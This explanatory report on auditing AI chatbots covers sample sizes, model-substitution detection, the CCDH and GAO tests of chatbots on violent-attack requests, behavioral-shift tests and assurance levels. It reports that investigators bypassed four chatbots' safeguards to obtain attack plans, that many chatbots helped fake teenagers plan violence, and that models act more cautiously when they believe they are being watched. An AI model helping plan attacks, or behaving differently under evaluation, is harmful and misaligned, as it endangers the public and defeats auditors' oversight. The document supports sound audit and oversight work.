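Very few queries are enough to detect a service that answers every query with another model. With 17 models available through OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models, IRIS needed batches of only eight answers to rank a substitute as more suspicious than the real model 99% of the time. A service that replaces the model only occasionally is harder to detect. To rank such a service as more suspicious than an honest one 95% of the time, IRIS needed about 64 queries if the service replaced the model on 5% of them, 32 for 10%, 16 for 20% and 8 for 40%. In each case, the substitute gives about three of the answers, much as in the rule of three.

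A practical test also has to limit false accusations. With 80 queries, IRIS detected a 30% replacement rate 85% of the time on average and wrongly flagged 1.7% of honest batches. The 85% covers only the 218 of 272 model pairs that were different enough to test. Many of the other 54 pairs were closely related models. This is a serious limitation for an auditor, because a developer who wants to pass an audit would probably substitute a more cautious version of the same model.

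IRIS can also flag honest services. It distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of companies running the same open model, because they used different numerical precision or software. A dishonest service could prepare for such checks, since other researchers have trained a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint.

An outside auditor of a closed model may have no trusted copy, because the developer controls every copy. The auditor can instead collect reference answers through a covert customer account and test whether the account the developer knows about gets the same model. A match doesn't prove that both accounts get the same treatment. For example, a filter that blocks only dangerous cleaning advice doesn't affect requests for random digits, so the auditor still has to compare the two accounts' answers to questions about cleaning products.

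## What published audits found and what they could prove

Before applying the earlier calculations to a published audit, a reader has to work out what the auditor did. Two audits that made the news in 2026, for example, had nearly opposite designs. In one, researchers ran short scripted conversations on ten chatbots. In the other, government investigators worked on each of four chatbots until it produced an attack plan.

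### A fixed script on ten chatbots

The nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) and CNN tested ten popular chatbots in November and December 2025. The researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios, including school shootings, assassinations and synagogue bombings, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. They modeled the scenarios on real US and European attacks and included clues such as racist language, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*.

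Each conversation had four prompts. The first two suggested that the user might be violent, and the last two asked for practical help, such as where to buy a gun. The researchers tried each combination twice and collected 720 answers, according to Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence*. That makes 72 answers per chatbot, which fits 18 scenarios tried twice each, with two requests for help per try.

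The script was fixed, as in a shallow audit, but the test needed more than one turn. Where to buy a gun is an ordinary question in much of the United States, and it becomes alarming only after two messages about revenge. Asking it in a single turn would have tested a different rule. To learn how much the earlier messages affect a chatbot's answers, an auditor can also ask the last two questions in a new conversation. If the chatbot refuses equally often in both conversations, the earlier messages made no difference.

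The ten chatbots gave "actionable assistance" in about 75% of answers and discouraged violence in 12%. Eight of them helped more than half the time, including Perplexity (100% of its answers) and Meta AI (97%). The other two, Claude and Snapchat's My AI, refused more than half the time, with Claude refusing in 49 of 72 answers.

The headline figure of eight in ten is a count of chatbots, so one that helped in 51% of its answers would count as much as Perplexity. The published rates suggest that most of the eight helped far more often than that. Claude helped in at most 32% of its answers and My AI in less than half. For the overall rate to reach 75%, the six chatbots other than Claude, My AI, Perplexity and Meta AI must have averaged about 78% or more.

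Two 76% figures in the press coverage measure different things. Gizmodo reports that chatbots gave helpful answers to US accounts 76% of the time, while Engadget reports that Claude discouraged violence 76% of the time. The second figure is about 55 of 72 answers, six more than Claude's 49 refusals. If both counts cover the same answers, Claude sometimes discouraged violence without refusing, so its score depends on whether the auditor counts refusals or discouragement.

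### What 72 answers can support

The 72 answers from each chatbot are not independent, because each scenario produced four of them, two from each run of the same script. The design effect given earlier shows how much this could matter. The table gives the 95% Wilson interval for Claude's refusal rate of 68%, and the upper limit on the failure rate if a chatbot had failed in none of its 72 answers.

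| Correlation between answers to one scenario | Equivalent independent answers | Claude's refusal rate | Upper limit after 72 answers without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 57% to 78% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 29 | 50% to 82% | 10% |
| 1 | 18 | 45% to 85% | 15% |

At the highest correlation, the data don't show that Claude refuses more than half the time. They still show that Claude fails less often than Perplexity, because 18 failures in 18 independent trials would put Perplexity's failure rate above 85% with 95% confidence, while Claude's would be at most 55%. The test can't distinguish Perplexity from Meta AI, because their results differ by only two answers. If the two chatbots were equally likely to help, both answers would come from the same chatbot about half the time.

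These intervals apply to other scenarios CCDH could equally well have written. The researchers did not draw the 18 scenarios from real conversations, so 75% is not the failure rate for teenage users in general or for those planning violence. It also gives every chatbot equal weight, so Replika counts as much as ChatGPT. Estimating what a typical teenager would encounter would require weighting each chatbot's result by its share of teenage use.

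The strongest claim is that in late 2025, given the same 18 scripts from accounts presented as belonging to 13-year-olds, eight chatbots usually helped and two usually refused. CCDH's own summary, which beSpacific's *Killer Apps* reproduces, goes further. It says Claude and My AI "consistently refused", although 23 of Claude's 72 answers were not refusals. It also accuses most companies of choosing not to use safeguards that exist. Claude's results show that a chatbot can refuse most of these requests, but the other chatbots' answers can't show whether their developers chose to leave safeguards out or tried and failed to make them work.

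### Testing again after a fix

Several companies replied that the results were out of date. According to Gizmodo, Meta and Microsoft said they had made fixes, Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models, and Character.AI pointed to its disclaimers. An auditor can rerun the test to check whether the fixes and new models changed the results.

Suppose Meta AI fails in none of 72 answers on the second test. The drop from 97% would be far too large to explain by chance, but the result would still be consistent with a true failure rate as high as about 4%, or 15% if answers to the same scenario always agree. Lowering the upper limit to 1% would require 299 different scenarios with one scored answer each. That is about four times as many scored answers as before but nearly 17 times as many scenarios, so most of the extra work would be writing scenarios.

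The scenarios should also be new, in case the company has corrected only the answers to the old ones.

### Investigators against four chatbots

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), whose audit manual includes the sampling plans described earlier, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, completed in October and released in November, reports that each platform produced feasible information for an attack in less than 12 hours.

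Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that GAO chose the four most used platforms as of April 2026 and, after consulting experts, two scenarios. One scenario involved an improvised explosive device and the other the electrical grid, and GAO randomly assigned two platforms to each. It ran the test once per platform, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

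The prompts from GAO's investigators triggered safeguards on all four platforms, including refusals, removal of information and account suspensions. The investigators kept going and bypassed the safeguards each time with common techniques. An auditor who stopped at the first refusal could have reported that the safeguards worked on every platform. The test was a deep adversarial audit, with one attack campaign against each platform.

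GAO then used research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including the commander of a fire department's bomb squad, to check that the information was viable. Such checks are essential when a finding depends on four results, because a chatbot can give detailed instructions that don't work. In CCDH's test, by contrast, a few wrongly scored answers out of 720 would hardly change the average.

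### Why four successes give no rate or ranking

GAO's test proves that a determined user could get past the safeguards on each of the four platforms as they were in spring 2026. One verified success on each is enough to prove this, however often the platforms refused on other occasions.

GAO's tests provide only a weak estimate of how often such campaigns succeed. A platform that resists half of them has a 50% chance of producing the result GAO saw, and one that resists 90% has a 10% chance. With one success in one campaign, the lower limit on a platform's success rate is only 5% at 95% confidence. If the four tests are treated as a random sample of campaigns against popular chatbots, the lower limit on their average success rate rises to 47%. But GAO chose the four platforms and two scenarios rather than sampling them at random, and other attackers may have more or less skill than its investigators.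 GAO also notes that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

The success rate per query could be far lower than the rate per campaign. An attacker has a 95% chance of at least one success with 3 independent queries that each work 63% of the time, or with 300 that each work 1% of the time. Both campaigns might fit into 12 hours, but the chatbot in the second is much more resistant. Ordinary users, who aren't trying to bypass anything, would encounter such failures even less often.

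The test can't rank the platforms either, since all four failed. Even if one had passed, it would have faced only one of the two scenarios, so a reader couldn't have known whether the platform was safer or its scenario was easier to pass. Random assignment kept the investigators from choosing which platform faced which scenario, but it can't balance out differences between scenarios with only two platforms in each. GAO also labeled the results A to D without naming the platforms.

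GAO would need to run repeated campaigns to rank the platforms. It would need about 20 campaigns against each platform in the same scenario to distinguish, with 80% power, one that fails in 90% of campaigns from one that fails in 50%. Testing four platforms in two scenarios would then take 160 campaigns, or up to 1,920 hours at 12 hours each.

GAO's broader conclusions need other evidence. Kevin Walsh, who directs its information technology and cybersecurity audits, told reporters that the technology "can be dangerous" and that its misuse is a growing risk. The test supports the first statement, but tests from a single season can't show that the risk is growing. GAO also states that the information was not new and that the platforms turned it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. An auditor could measure the time saved by giving the same task to testers with and without a chatbot.

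The test also measured only the platforms' answers. The companies told GAO that they have several layers of security to catch wrongdoing. A suspended account might lead to an investigation of a real attacker, but the test can't show how often that would happen.

### The same model in different products

Snapchat's My AI usually refused in CCDH's test, while ChatGPT usually helped. Gizmodo describes My AI as a wrapper around ChatGPT, meaning it passes messages to another company's model. If so, the difference may come from Snapchat's instructions and filters, or from a different version of the model. Either way, a result for a model doesn't automatically apply to a product built on it.

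An audit by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) measures the safety of a model accessed through its developer API and of the public chat website as two separate systems. The website can add filters, standing instructions and other protections. The audit treats the difference between the two results as the safety that the consumer product adds.

The gap is informative only if the auditor measures it precisely enough. Suppose the API version fails on 10% of 500 queries and the website fails on 4% of another 500. The gap is 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points. Sending the same 500 queries to both systems would usually give a more precise comparison, because differences between the queries would largely cancel out. The website can also fail more often than the API version, for example if its instructions encourage the model to be more agreeable.

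### When a refusal is the failure

CCDH counted refusals in a chatbot's favor, but in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, counted them against the models. The Board asked ten commercial models for material critical of governments and leaders, such as flyers and poems. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about countries with permissive rules on speech and 34% of requests about countries with restrictive ones.

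A chatbot that refused every request would get a perfect score from CCDH and the worst possible score from the Board. A low failure rate on harmful requests is therefore weak evidence of good judgment unless the chatbot also answers legitimate requests.

The Board's main result is a difference between two groups of requests, so it doesn't require a sample of real traffic. Detecting a difference as large as 14% against 34% with 80% power takes only about 70 independent requests per group. But requests about the same government are likely to get similar treatment, so the number of governments matters too. The cause of the difference is harder to establish, since the models may have learned different things about the two groups of countries. An auditor could narrow down the cause by writing requests about invented leaders and changing only the country.

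The Board also reports that it reached the models through standard commercial interfaces from Google and Microsoft, hosted mainly in the United States, and sent the queries from an internet address in Australia. The results therefore don't cover the developers' own chat apps or show what a user in a restrictive country would receive.

### Details that audit reports often omit

Failing to define the sampling frame is the most serious omission in a report that gives a failure rate. If 1 in 100,000 of a chatbot's conversations resembled CCDH's scenarios and the chatbot helped in 75% of those, the failure would occur in 0.75 of every 100,000 conversations. CCDH's test provides an estimate of the 75%, but only the company's logs could provide the 1 in 100,000.

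Percentages also need counts and intervals. Gizmodo, Engadget and Security Management report chatbot rates without intervals. Meta AI's 97% corresponds to 70 of 72 answers, with an interval of 90% to 99% if the answers are independent. The same percentage from 7,200 answers would have an interval of 96.8% to 97.6%. Readers can calculate the interval from the counts, but to correct it for clustering they also need to know how many scenarios the answers came from.

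The count of attempts is often the most useful number missing from reports of adversarial audits. GAO's summary gives effort in hours, but the number of attempts in an hour depends on how fast the investigators work and how long they think between messages. A fuller report would give the number of queries, new conversations and accounts, including those that led nowhere. GAO redacted details to prevent misuse, but an auditor can publish these counts without revealing its techniques. If a similar investigation found no problems, the result would be harder to interpret, because outside auditors can't plant faults in ChatGPT or Gemini to check whether their methods would find them, as researchers did with their own models for AuditBench.

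Product names don't identify what the auditor tested. "ChatGPT" may refer to several models, and its answers can depend on the user's age, location, subscription and settings. CCDH's accounts presented the user as 13, so an adult might get different answers. GAO withheld information about the models, so outsiders can't check whether a later version fixes the problem.

Model updates can make even a well-documented result out of date. GAO tested in spring 2026 and released its findings in November. By then, all four companies said they had improved their models and safeguards. The findings still apply to the versions GAO tested, but a buyer in November needed a new test. Fixed scripts help here because another auditor can repeat them on the new version.

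### Three audits compared

The table adds Cisco's comparison of 15 models, which combined a large fixed test with adaptive attacks, to the two audits of violent requests.

| | CCDH and CNN | Cisco | GAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 10 chatbots | 15 closed models | 4 chatbots |
| Amount of testing | 72 scored answers per chatbot | 2,006 single-turn prompts and about 466 multi-turn attacks per model | One campaign per chatbot |
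| Choice of queries | 18 scenarios written by the researchers | Attack prompts selected partly for high success rates | Two scenarios chosen after consulting experts |
| Conversation length | Four prompts | One turn, or several | Not fixed; a result in under 12 hours |
| Adaptation | None | In the multi-turn attacks | Investigators worked around the safeguards |
| Main finding | Eight chatbots usually helped | Eight models' attack success rates differed by over 15 points between the two tests | All four produced feasible attack information |
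| Strongest claim | On these scripts, some chatbots refused far more often than others | A single-turn score can't replace a multi-turn test | A determined user could defeat each chatbot's safeguards at the time |
| Failure rate in ordinary use | No | No | No |

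## Audit designs for small, medium and large budgets

An auditor who spends the whole budget on one kind of query can be almost certain of finding one of the shop's faults but have almost no chance of finding the other two. Dividing the queries between different samples avoids this. The table gives designs for budgets of £500, £2,000 and £30,000, assuming each answer costs £1 to run and score and not counting the time people spend planning and investigating.

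| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random single-turn queries | 300 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Queries in the suspect stratum | None | 150 | 1,500 |
| Conversations of 20 turns | 10 | 50 | 300 |
| Conversations of 100 turns | None | None | 20 |
| Team investigations | None | None | 32, of 500 queries each |
| Follow-up queries | None | Up to 550 | Up to 1,500 |
| Total queries | 500 | Up to 2,000 | Up to 30,000 |
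| Chance of detecting Fault A | 95% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| Chance of detecting Fault B | 0.3% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| Chance of detecting Fault C | 45% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

Each fault's detection probability is based only on the sample best suited to finding it. The probabilities also assume that the judge misses nothing and that the assistant behaves the same under test as in use.

### The small audit

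The small audit, with 500 queries, suits a first look at a low-risk product. The auditor draws 300 queries at random from recent logs and sends each one once, in a new conversation. The auditor uses the other 200 for ten 20-turn conversations on randomly chosen topics. One person can read all 500 answers in about eight hours, at a minute each.

The auditor runs every planned query, whatever the first results are, because stopping at the first failure would distort the failure rate. If an answer is dangerous, the auditor should tell the shop immediately and then continue with the sample.

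If the auditor finds no failures, the report may end: "We are 95% confident that the assistant fails on fewer than 1% of queries like those in the June logs, but from ten long conversations we can't rule out a fault that affects a quarter of such conversations." The report should also list the dangerous topics the auditor did not sample separately, since this design will almost certainly miss Fault B.

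### The medium audit

The medium audit adds a sample from each stratum where a failure would be especially harmful. For the shop, this means 150 questions about combining cleaning products. The auditor weights their results by the stratum's share of traffic when estimating the overall failure rate. With 50 conversations of 20 turns, the planned part comes to 1,450 turns:

| Part of the audit | Turns | Fault it targets | Detection probability |
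|---|---|---|---|
| 300 random queries | 300 | A | 1 − 0.99^300 = 95.1% |
| 150 queries in the suspect stratum | 150 | B | 1 − 0.98^150 = 95.2% |
| 50 conversations of 20 turns | 1,000 | C | 1 − 0.99^300 = 95.1% |

The three samples are independent, so the chance of detecting all three faults is 0.951 × 0.952 × 0.951, or 86%. Raising that to 95% would take 406 random queries, 202 queries in the suspect stratum and 68 long conversations, for a total of 1,968 turns. If the auditor instead used the original 1,450 turns for random single queries, Fault A would almost certainly appear, but the chance of detecting Fault B would be 1.4%, and Fault C could not appear.

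This plan works poorly if the judge misses many failures. The chance of detecting all three faults falls from 86% to 81% if the judge catches 90% of failures, and to 9% if it catches only 20%. People can read all 1,450 answers in about 24 hours, so they should do that and use a model judge only as a second check.

The auditor uses the remaining 550 queries to follow up every oddity, including answers that break no rule. The auditor tries about 20 variations of each, then concentrates on the oddities that still look suspicious. Reproducing a failure that occurs in 1% of attempts could take 300 of the 550 queries. The follow-up ends when the auditor has reproduced or explained every oddity, or has used up the queries and listed the rest as unresolved. The follow-up results don't count toward the failure rates.

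After a clean result, the report may end: "With 95% confidence in each case, the assistant fails on fewer than 1% of queries like those in the June logs, 2% of questions about combining cleaning products, and 6% of 20-turn conversations." Confidence that all three limits hold together is only about 86%.

The second limit is still much too high, because it would allow about ten dangerous recommendations a year. A limit of one a year would require about 1,500 queries without a failure, so the large audit includes that many.

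### If the auditor suspects the wrong topic

The medium audit has a good chance of finding Fault B only if the auditor picks the right stratum. The table shows what happens when the same 150 queries go elsewhere:

| Where the 150 queries go | Chance of detecting Fault B | Chance of detecting all three faults |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about combining cleaning products | 95% | 86% |
| Five suspect topics, including the right one, with 30 queries each | 45% | 41% |
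| Any mention of a cleaning product | 14% | 13% |
| Questions about garden chemicals | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Even in the worst case, the auditor still has a 90% chance of detecting both Fault A and Fault C.

An auditor who suspects five topics can do better than an equal split by searching in two steps, as in the adaptive audit described earlier. Running 20 queries on each topic, then the remaining 50 on the topic with the most missing safety warnings, raises the chance of detecting Fault B from 45% to about 75%, as long as missing warnings are unusual on the other topics.

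### The large audit

The large audit uses bigger samples and measures how often investigators miss a fault. It suits a developer, or a business whose model developer will cooperate. The shop can't arrange all of it alone, because it rents its model. The shop also receives too few questions about combining products for a sample of 1,500. To reach that number, the auditor would need three years of logs, or new wordings of the questions that differ clearly from one another.

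Four teams investigate separately and don't share findings until the end. Each team examines eight models, with 500 queries per model. One model is the real assistant, five are copies with planted faults, and two are harmless copies that went through similar training. The teams don't know which is which. The faults should differ from one another and be planted using several methods, as in AuditBench.

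If the teams find 18 of the 20 planted faults, their catch rate is 90%, with a 95% interval of 70% to 97%. This rate estimates how often a single team catches a fault. Measuring how often all four teams would miss the same fault requires giving them the same copies, so the same budget tests fewer different faults.

The overlap between the teams' findings on the real assistant can also be used to estimate the total number of faults. If one team finds eight faults, another finds six, and four are on both lists, ecologists' standard method for estimating animal populations gives 8 × 6 / 4, or 12 faults, of which the teams have found ten. The true total is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easiest faults first.

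With white-box access, the auditors can also train a copy of the model further to check for hidden abilities, and sample rare failures from a less safe copy.

The auditors take the random sample last so they can use it to check the teams' work. If they find more than a few kinds of unlisted failures in it, they run another round of investigations. Reading the 12,500 planned answers would take over 200 hours, so a model judge scores them, and people check every flagged answer, a sample of unflagged answers and the judge's results on known failures. If the judge catches 90% of failures, the auditors divide each upper limit by 0.9.

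If the judge misses almost no failures, the report may conclude: "With 95% confidence in each case, the assistant fails on fewer than 0.1% of ordinary queries, 0.2% of questions about combining cleaning products, and 1% of 20-turn conversations. Our teams found no other faults in it, and they found 18 of the 20 faults we planted in copies of it."

### How well supported the designs are

| Recommendation | Basis |
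|---|---|
| Sample sizes | Calculation, once someone has chosen the tolerable rates |
| A separate sample for dangerous topics | Calculation; choosing the topics is judgment |
| 20 turns per conversation | Judgment; no experiment shows where most faults begin |
| Reading odd transcripts, not just average scores | Evidence from Anthropic's test with planted saboteurs, which covered only five models |
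| Several separate investigations | Some evidence, since pooling runs helped one auditing agent; using four teams is judgment |
| Planted faults | Evidence that auditors' miss rates vary widely; the number of copies is judgment |
| White-box access only after black-box testing | Judgment, based on mixed experimental results |

### When to tighten or relax the checks

Factories that receive goods in batches have long had rules for changing how strictly they inspect. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), since cancelled, starts with normal inspection and switches as follows:

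| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Two of five or fewer consecutive batches fail |
| Tightened to normal | Five consecutive batches pass |
| Normal to reduced | Ten consecutive batches pass with few defects in total, production is steady, and reduced inspection is considered desirable |
| Reduced to normal | A batch fails, or production becomes irregular |
| Tightened to stopped | Five batches fail during tightened inspection |

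After a stop, inspection resumes only when the producer has corrected the problem, and then at the tightened level. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* gives the same conditions for tightening and stopping under the international standard. The current edition, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), explains that these rules protect the customer when quality falls and reward a consistently good producer with cheaper inspection. This edition also lets inspectors skip randomly chosen batches from producers who qualify.

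The shop could treat each monthly audit as a batch. Suppose the auditor runs 473 queries a month and allows one failed query. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.1% has about a 6% chance of failing two or more of any five audits. If the rate rises to 1%, the assistant has a 90% chance of failing both of the next two audits. Under these rules, a serious decline is therefore found quickly and a good assistant is rarely penalized.

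Nobody has shown that these rules suit AI systems. ISO intends them for a continuing series of batches from one production process. A new model is arguably a new process, so good results from the old model shouldn't justify lighter checks on the new one. The Department of Defense plans are also unsuitable for defect rates below 0.01%, so they can't cover Fault B's rate across all traffic. They can still cover its 2% rate within the stratum.

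The 1989 standard applies the switching rules separately to each class of defect. The shop should do the same, so that a good record on delivery charges doesn't reduce the checks on cleaning advice. A single confirmed case of dangerous advice should be enough to move from the small audit to the medium one. Both recommendations are judgments.

### When to audit again

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) consider annual, quarterly and continuous audits, and reviews after particular events. They judge that audits of a model's behavior cost more and go out of date faster than audits of the surrounding systems or of a company's governance. They cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so an annual audit would examine only about one release in three.

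Brundage and colleagues recommend basing the frequency of each check on how quickly its subject changes. A company's governance might need a review once or twice a year, a new release should trigger its own review, and automated checks should run continuously on the model's behavior. Each conclusion should specify the model version and settings it depends on, and should lapse when those change materially. There is no consensus yet on how large a change must be to count as material.

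An auditor should also return to check that the developer has fixed what the audit found. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) examined 179 significant-risk findings from outside evaluations of leading AI models. The companies had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response to 154 of them (86%). Some companies may have fixed problems without announcing it, but a customer can't know that unless someone repeats the test.

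### Checking results as they come in

Frequent testing makes false alarms more likely. If each monthly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, an unchanged model has a 46% chance of triggering at least one in a year. Checking a single sample repeatedly as it grows also raises the chance of a false alarm, from 5% with one check to about 19% with ten evenly spaced checks.

In a sequential test, the auditor can check the result after every answer. Suppose the shop wants to pass an assistant with a failure rate of 0.1% and reject one with a rate of 1%. The auditor starts with a score of 1. Each correct answer multiplies the score by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each failure multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1. These multipliers are likelihood ratios in favor of the lower rate. The assistant passes if the score reaches 20.

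If the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is:

0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1

The score therefore does not tend to grow. Ville's inequality implies that the chance of it ever reaching 20 is at most 1/20, or 5%, however often the auditor looks.

An assistant with no failures passes after 332 queries, 33 more than under the fixed plan of 299. Each failure adds about 255 queries to the number needed to pass. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, passing takes about 445 queries on average. The auditor also needs a maximum, such as 1,500 queries, after which the audit ends without a pass. With that maximum, an assistant with a failure rate of 0.1% passes at least 98% of the time, compared with 74% under the 299-query plan and 92% under the 473-query plan.

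### Detecting a change in behavior

A sequential test can also compare a new model with the one that passed the last audit. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, describe one that needs only black-box access. The auditor sends each prompt to both models, and a scoring program gives each answer a number from 0 to 1, for example for how toxic (rude or abusive) it is. The evidence for a change is W, which starts at 1 and is updated after each prompt:

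W_t = W_(t−1) × [1 + φ(b_t) − φ(b′_t)] / e^ε

Here b_t and b′_t are the scores of the old and new models' answers. The function φ is a small neural network that learns from earlier answers which scores distinguish the two models, and its output serves as a bet on the next difference. If the models behave alike, no betting strategy makes W grow on average, so the chance that W ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. A larger tolerance, ε, shrinks W at every step, so the auditor accepts larger changes.

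The researchers tried the test on three small open models. They trained away the models' safety behavior and saved ten altered versions of each. When set to allow no change, the test detected almost 80% of even the least altered versions within 2,000 prompts, and it needed fewer prompts for larger changes. It raised false alarms in fewer than 5% of comparisons of a model with itself. The researchers repeated those comparisons only 24 times per model, so the evidence for the 5% limit comes mainly from the proof.

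Another experiment shows why an auditor should repeat tests that seem unrelated to an update. Richter and colleagues trained one of the models on ordinary tasks, and its answers became more toxic. One of the resulting versions, whose training tasks included describing code and detecting stereotypes, was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less.

To use this method, the shop has to save answers from the assistant that passed, in case the developer withdraws the model. It also needs a reliable way to score each behavior it wants to monitor. The test isn't designed to detect isolated changes, such as a hidden trigger that ordinary prompts don't activate. The shop would therefore need a separate test on questions about combining cleaning products to detect Fault B after an update.

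### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that tell readers how far they can rely on an audit of a leading AI developer:

| Level | Time | Access | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | API access to several model versions, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Abilities that take sophisticated methods to reveal; deliberate concealment |
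| AAL-2, moderate | At least months | A partial view of the models' internals, extensive documents and staff interviews | Careless safety practices; selective reporting of good results | Problems in systems that the auditors did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
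| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for developers of advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026, they considered only AAL-1 immediately achievable.

The levels describe time, access and trust, but set no minimum number of queries or detection probability. One three-week AAL-1 audit could run 300 queries and another 300,000. The proposal calls for tests that cover a representative range of real inputs, and for strong attacks on the safeguards. But AAL-2 auditors assume that the areas they sampled are representative. A report should therefore state its sampling plan as well as its level. The small and medium designs need no more than API access and the logs,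 while the large one needs the white-box access of AAL-3.

One objection to the levels is their cost. A very uncertain estimate is $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels. The authors suggest using the lower levels where an audit's errors would do less harm. Even AAL-1 is far too expensive for the shop, though the levels weren't meant for businesses like it.

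Independence is a harder problem. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a poorly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. Brundage and colleagues require the auditor's payment to come from someone other than the audited company only at AAL-3 and above. The cheapest audits, which are likely to be the most common, would therefore have the weakest protection against pressure from the client.

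Closer access can also make auditors less independent. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) recommends giving outside evaluators employee-like access, with continuous assessment, detailed reports at least quarterly and clear procedures for escalating concerns. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, told Krywko that embedding auditors among a company's staff is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the auditors and publishing the terms of their contract would reduce this risk, but neither would eliminate it.

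The model may also answer embedded auditors differently than it answers customers. Krywko reports that Transluce found leading models were somewhat more cautious when they believed they were talking to an AI company's employees, although the effects were small on average. Auditors should therefore run their random samples from ordinary customer accounts, even if they are embedded at the company.

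Six US companies have pledged to hire external auditors, who may start work before the companies have set many standards to check against. According to Stan, the companies' deadline for minimum internal standards on safety controls is a month after their hiring deadline.

### Reporting checklist

An audit report should contain the items below. "Calculation" means that readers need the item to work out or interpret the result. "Evidence" means that published tests show how much the item matters, and "judgment" means that we recommend it mainly as good practice.

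| The report should state | Basis |
|---|---|
| The rule, the scoring rule and the date on which the auditor fixed them | Calculation |
| The product, model version, settings, account type and test dates | Evidence |
| The sampling frame, its exclusions and how the auditor drew the queries | Calculation |
| The number of distinct prompts, repeats, conversations and turns, including abandoned attempts | Calculation |
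| Failures as counts, with intervals, for each stratum and range of turns | Calculation |
| Upper limits wherever the auditor found no failures | Calculation |
| The judge's error rates and how many flagged and unflagged answers people checked | Evidence |
| The planned sample size, the stopping rule and any interim checks | Calculation |
| Every oddity and what the follow-up found, separate from the failure rates | Judgment |
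| How many planted faults the auditors found, and how often they accused harmless copies | Evidence |
| Signs that the model recognized the test, and what the auditor did about them | Evidence |
| The auditor's access, who paid, and who could edit or redact the report | Judgment |
| Which changes end the result's validity, and when the next audit is due | Judgment |
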